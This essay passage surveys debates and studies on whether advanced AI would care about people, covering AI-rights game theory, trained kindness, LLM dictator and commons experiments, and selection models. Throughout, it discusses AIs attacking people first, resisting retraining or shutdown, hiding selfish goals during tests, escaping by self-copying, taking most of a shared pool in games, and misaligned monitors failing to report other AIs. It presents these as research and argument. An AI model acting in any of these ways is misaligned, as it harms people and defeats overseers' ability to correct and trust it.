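Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law to make peace more profitable. Companies currently own their AI systems and can shut down or retrain any whose goals they dislike. An AI that wants to pursue its own goals therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who know this have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Ruth and Adam's harvest, multiplied by 1,000. Each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

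The obvious remedy is to give AIs some basic protection, such as a right not to be deleted, but this solution is fragile. Suppose that under such a right, an AI that obeys people gets 1,500 and people get 3,500 from its work. The AI then does better to obey than to fight for 1,000. But if attacking alone were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, they would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. The right also makes people worse off whenever it makes AIs better off, so AIs would have reason to doubt that people would respect it for long.

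Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue when someone harms them, as companies do. They expect people and AIs to make billions of small deals, in which people might provide computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Each deal benefits both sides, so destroying the other side means losing all the later ones. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Owning property would also give AIs something to lose, so fines would deter them.

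Suppose trade raises each side's payoff from peace by 3,000, to 6,000. That is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But if trade with people added only 1,000 to the AI's payoff, peace would be worth 4,000 to it, and it would do better to attack.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal has such a limit. They apply it to moderately powerful AIs, which would face real risks in a conflict, and say that much stronger ones "may simply not need anything from humans". They expect moderately powerful AIs to be the main kind in the short and medium term, and think comparative advantage could keep people useful long after AI is better at everything. So they and Mohseni mostly disagree about how long the AI will gain enough from trade. He argues that those gains disappear as θ approaches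 1. If laws still protected people after that, someone would have to enforce them against the AI, and the enforcer might have to be another AI that cared about people.

Contracts also require a party that a court can identify, but an AI can copy itself or disappear. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AIs would run and people would own. The company would hold the money and computing power its AIs needed for their goals, and the risk of losing these would give the AIs a reason to obey the law. This too works only while a court can seize what the company owns.

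### Whether an AI would have any reason to harm people

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) also supports legal rights for AIs, but is optimistic about the long run for a different reason. As people become less important to the economy, AI will be able to harm them more easily but will have less to gain by it. Barnett compares people in that future to hunter-gatherers today, who could hardly defend themselves against a modern state but almost never stand in the way of anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them would have a much stronger reason to oppose them.

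A more worrying comparison is with wild animals, which people often harm without meaning to when they clear a forest. Barnett thinks AI would treat people better, because people can negotiate and keep agreements, and might use technology to improve their own abilities. AIs might also adopt rules that protect weaker agents, since each AI can expect more capable ones to overtake it, much as workers support pensions they expect to need. But such rules might cover outdated AIs and leave people out.

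A critic replied to Barnett that peaceful bargains could amount to extortion. An AI able to release a deadly virus could demand money not to, and people would sensibly pay. Another AI could then make the same threat and ask for more. As people grew weaker, the agreements would get worse, until the best offer was a painless death. The same thing happens to Adam once Ruth can dam the stream. Barnett answered that AI would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if it had never existed, and could expect something like a comfortable retirement.

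Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people would lose nothing if bargaining failed with an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything they have. They disagree about whether an advanced AI would be like that. If its goals are insatiable, it will eventually want the land and energy people use, even if people are no threat to it. Hunter-gatherers were no threat to most farmers either, but farmers took much of their land to grow crops.

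If people want to be able to correct an AI as well as live comfortably, even an AI with limited goals would have to care about them to some extent. Mohseni shows this in a version of the model where people put a weight c on control, and ρ is the chance that they will use it to change what the AI does. If the AI has all the bargaining power and expects to achieve its goal fully unless people interfere, it will leave them in control only if α, which measures how much it cares about them, is at least ρ/(ρ + c). When c is 0.5, the minimum α is 0.17 if the chance of correction is 10%, and 0.5 if the chance is 50%. So the more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it has to care about them before it will accept their oversight.

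## Whether training can supply the concern that need once supplied

A Maremma sheepdog will fight a wolf to protect a flock, although it needs nothing from the sheep. Over many generations, shepherds, who did need the sheep, made the dogs protective by breeding those that guarded well, getting rid of those that chased lambs, and raising puppies among the flock so that they would bond with it.

The strongest reply to the argument about AI is that developers could train an AI to care about people without needing them, since its values come from human writing and its developers' choices. Someone who makes this reply can still accept that need produced most human kindness, because training might produce kindness in another way.

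### How training differs from evolution

Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and in Tomasello and colleagues' account, concern for others spread because foraging partners were useful. Training can reward concern directly. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, including love letters, sermons and abolitionist pamphlets. Developers then reward the kinds of answers they want, and they can reward a considerate answer even if it doesn't benefit the model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to care about the people it talks to and the people its actions affect.

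Human writing also contains defences of slavery and often treats killing animals for food as ordinary. A model could learn from it that the strong treat the weak well when doing so requires little sacrifice. So developers have to choose which parts of human behaviour to reinforce. At present they have commercial reasons to choose kindness, since few customers want an assistant that cheats them. Need still plays a part, but the need is the developer's instead of the AI's. If developers stopped needing the public, people would have to rely on whatever concern earlier training had produced.

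### Yudkowsky and Soares on where kindness came from

Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness depended on conditions that training doesn't repeat. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they guess that empathy began as a shortcut. Early humans needed to know who would help or betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each person had one much like everyone else's, so they could imagine being the other person and see what they would think. They came to feel some of what they imagined, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe.

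On this account, friendship is a remnant of the need for allies. Affection for friends, partners and relatives broadened into general goodwill because people weren't yet clever enough to work out exactly whom it benefited them to help. A species that was better at mathematics before it began living in large groups might have evolved to favour each relative by an exact amount and feel nothing for anyone else.

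An AI doesn't begin training with a humanlike brain to use as a template for understanding people, so it has to learn from the outside what hurts them. It could become very good at this without minding when people get hurt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which works without the blood a human arm needs. They would not be shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us, and they think an AI is much less likely to develop such concern by itself.

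They also doubt that developers could raise an AI like a child, because a child's upbringing works on a human brain and the same lessons might affect another kind of mind quite differently. They don't think the problem is impossible, and they expect researchers could make progress if they had many decades and unlimited chances to try again.

The argument from mutual dependence is a good reason not to expect kindness to appear in AI unaided. It is weaker when developers are trying to produce kindness, because human kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it. An AI that learns to predict human writing also has to model how people feel in great detail. Experiments are needed to find out whether those models influence the AI's own choices.

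### Whether a little kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, argued in a 2023 debate with Soares that an AI might well care enough about people to spend a tiny share of its resources on them, though he also thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Humans kill cows when they gain something substantial by it, but he thought humanity would give up far more than a millionth of its resources to help weak creatures get what they want.

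An AI that controlled the Sun's whole output could meet humanity's energy needs with a tiny share of it. A trillionth is about 380 terawatts, or roughly 20 times humanity's current energy use. A millionth is more than 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky's long list of accidents weakened their case. If ten separate things each made people a little kinder, a different kind of mind would probably have some similar influences of its own. Developers train AI to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and reward it for at least appearing kind. But he found it persuasive that evolution mostly shaped people before they were clever enough to notice when kindness put them at a disadvantage, while developers keep training AI as it gets smarter. If that training included enough cases in which kindness was a serious handicap, the AI would eventually stop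 being kind.

Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and that most of them would not leave people alive and well. An AI might grant people's wishes, for example, but only the most careful might survive getting what they asked for. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy every fish's desires, but not if he could spend it on helping fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. Affection for dogs has gone wrong in this way, since people love pugs but have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

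The answer also depends on what form the kindness takes. Suppose an AI controls a million plots of land and people need one. If it reserves a millionth of its land for people, regardless of what else it could do there, they get their plot. If it instead weighs a small concern for their welfare against the value of a factory on that plot, they get nothing as soon as the factory is worth slightly more. Christiano measured kindness as a share of resources, so he could think a trillionth might be enough. Mohseni's AI weighs people's welfare against its other goals, so it has to care about them almost perfectly as it grows more capable. The way people treat chickens looks more like weighing their welfare against other goals than reserving resources for them.

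### How language models treat players who can't retaliate

Researchers have also had language models play the dictator game, which Henrich and colleagues used to measure generosity towards strangers. People give away about 28% of the money on average in that game, and usually offer around 40% in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave the dictator game to eight language models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama. They worded the request to divide $10 in ten ways and gave each version to each model ten times. Most models usually gave away half, and when Grok, Gemini and Llama departed from an equal split, they often gave away more. Only Qwen was noticeably more selfish. The recipient in this game can't reject the split, so fear of retaliation can't explain the models'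 generosity.

Their generosity sometimes depended on how the prompt was written. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", and longer background instructions made several models more generous. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested five models on seven games, including the dictator and ultimatum games, and varied the wording while keeping the payoffs the same. A model's choices under some wordings often poorly predicted its choices under another. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was more consistent than the others.

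In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In the dictator game, it gave away 46.4% of its money, but only 22.1% when the prompt told it to be selfish. The researchers found features inside the model that differed between its generous and selfish answers. Strengthening or weakening those features directly changed its behaviour in other games too. In a game where players decide how much money to trust a stranger with, the model normally handed over 16.4%, compared with 43.2% when the researchers shifted the features towards generosity and 2.8% when they shifted them towards selfishness.

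This model's generosity has an identifiable internal cause that works in several situations, which is some evidence that training can produce a general disposition. But anyone who controls the model can weaken that disposition or tell the model to be selfish.

Models behaved much worse when they had power over others for several rounds. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. All four copies were equal in one version, while in another, one copy was a king who chose last and could take everything left. If the king took an extra $12, his score for that round rose by 1 point and the other three lost 9 points between them.

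| Model | Games in which the pool lasted, equal players | Games in which it lasted, with a king | Average share of what was left that the king took each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 96% |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, survival fell by 72.7% with a king, and by 87.3% when the king could lie to the others about the size of the pool. It fell by 34.5% with a boss, who also chose last but could take no more than anyone else. Gemini-3.1-Flash did as well as GPT-4o with an honest king, and its king took only about 15% of what was left.

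A king who emptied the pool also ruined his own future, so the game doesn't cleanly test care. A purely selfish king who planned well would have held back until the end. In the successful games that Borah charts, GPT-4o and o3 did roughly that, taking little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, when the others' survival no longer mattered to them. Poor reasoning doesn't fully explain the collapses in other games. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount, and all six models in the table nearly always chose a steady plan over taking everything at once.

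These experiments are weak evidence about far more capable systems. The money was imaginary, so a model lost nothing by giving half of it away, and no model had plans of its own that the money could have served. Most of the models were small or already old by late 2026. A more capable AI might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that models that seem to deceive people in tests are mostly continuing the kind of story the test sets up. If he is right, a model that splits $10 equally may also be continuing a familiar story, in which decent people share.

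### Is AI more like a dog or a wolf?

Whether trained concern lasts depends partly on which AIs get copied. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour selfish AIs over ones that made sacrifices for people. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development is closer to domestication than to natural selection. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its breeding. By this standard AI is domesticated, since people decide which models to build, release and retire.

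Breeders can select for the opposite of selfishness. For many generations people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and so produced dogs that are mostly gentle and obedient. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues similarly that AI has no reason to develop a desire for power, because people select it for being useful.

But being useful to an owner is different from caring about people in general. A Maremma sheepdog protects the flock for a shepherd who will sell the lambs for meat. Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, since breeders have also produced attack dogs and an army could select AIs for killing.

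The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison is falsely reassuring. An illustration in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts AI with cows. Farmers selected cows for more milk, which made them no harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other animals. Boudry answers that people have bred chess programs to play better for decades, and they are as easy to control as ever. But an AI that runs a company needs a lot of information about people, whereas a chess program has none about those who might switch it off.

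The three also argue, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), that developers can test only how an AI behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may have to judge AI by its behaviour, but says dog breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes. But a dog can't work out that a breeder is testing it and then hide its aggression until someone has bought it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness arose. That seems right, but training could still give an AI unkind goals by accident, and the AI could then hide them.

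Both sides agree that an AI that copied itself without human supervision could be very dangerous, because selection would favour whichever copies were best at spreading. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by breaking into other computers. Boudry expects that some AIs will eventually escape. He thinks people would fight them as they fight computer viruses, with help from AIs that were still domesticated.

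### When less caring AIs spread

Mohseni works out how much policing it would take to keep caring AIs from losing out. Suppose there are many variants of an AI, and each spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. Caring variants leave a share x_a to people, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread when

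σq < x_a

Suppose caring variants give 10% of their resources to people and misaligned variants give nothing. Suppose also that monitors catch misaligned variants half the time and take 15% of their resources. A misaligned variant then loses 7.5% on average, which is less than the 10% a caring variant gives up, so misaligned variants spread.

| Share that caring variants leave to people | Chance of catching a misaligned variant | Share it loses when caught | Expected loss | Misaligned variants |
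|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | spread |
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | die out |
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 5% | spread |
| 5% | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | die out |

In the first row, caring variants keep 90% of their resources in each round of growth and misaligned ones keep 92.5% on average. If misaligned variants began as 1% of the population, they would make up half of it after about 168 rounds. The third row shows what could happen if AIs became better at hiding, which Mohseni thinks is likely as they become more capable.

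The more generous AIs are, the more strictly they need policing, because a variant that stops being generous keeps more for itself. Selection barely acts against very slight kindness. If caring variants left people only a millionth of their own resources, misaligned variants would need about 4.6 million rounds to grow from 1% of the population to half, even without any monitors. This supports Christiano's view that small amounts of kindness could survive.

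The problem is worse if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors may not report other misaligned AIs. In the second row, misaligned variants would still die out if they began as less than a fifth of the population, but above that, there would be too few honest monitors to stop them from taking over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

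One caring AI might not be enough to protect people either. If several AIs care about people, each benefits when another spends resources to help them, so each has some reason to leave the helping to others. In Mohseni's model, if even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share falls so far that they are no better off than before AI, and possibly worse off.

In the model, any loss is a sanction, including a developer retiring an AI or customers abandoning it. Domestication is therefore a case in which the expected loss is large. At present, an AI that treats customers badly may lose everything, because its developer can withdraw it. The model's implications become more worrying once AIs own resources and can use them to copy themselves.

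### Whether trained concern would keep widening

An AI trained on the English writing of 1700 would have found few objections to slavery and would probably have treated it as normal. People changed their minds over the next century and a half, and excluded people forced some of the changes. Enslaved people revolted in Saint-Domingue and Jamaica, and Randolph later threatened to fill Washington with marchers. Nobody could have put that kind of pressure on an AI that had nothing to fear from people.

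Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, on the website of their book about AI, that greater intelligence should not be expected to widen an AI's concern. They imagine an AI that wants only to make tiny titanium cubes. As it became smarter, it would make more cubes, but it would not start to value friendship or justice, because that would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that really cared about people would try to keep caring about them. This might make its concern very stable, along with any blind spots it had learned from the writing of its time.

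Some people become kinder as they learn more, partly because they want to be better than they are. Developers could try to train this wish into an AI, so that good arguments would widen its concern without any threat to it. The students who ate less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it show that arguments can widen people's concern, at least when the change requires little of them. But someone might also argue such an AI out of its concern.

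Wider concern might not be good for people either. An AI that gave equal weight to each of 8 billion people and 800 billion copies of AI systems would give people about 1% of its concern. It would have a larger moral circle than any human society has had, but people might still lose most of their land.

As long as developers can retrain an AI, they can supply concern for people that earlier training left out. People who think the AI neglects them can complain, sue, or take their money elsewhere, and developers who need customers have a reason to listen. Once nobody can retrain the AI, anyone it still neglects will have to persuade the AI itself.
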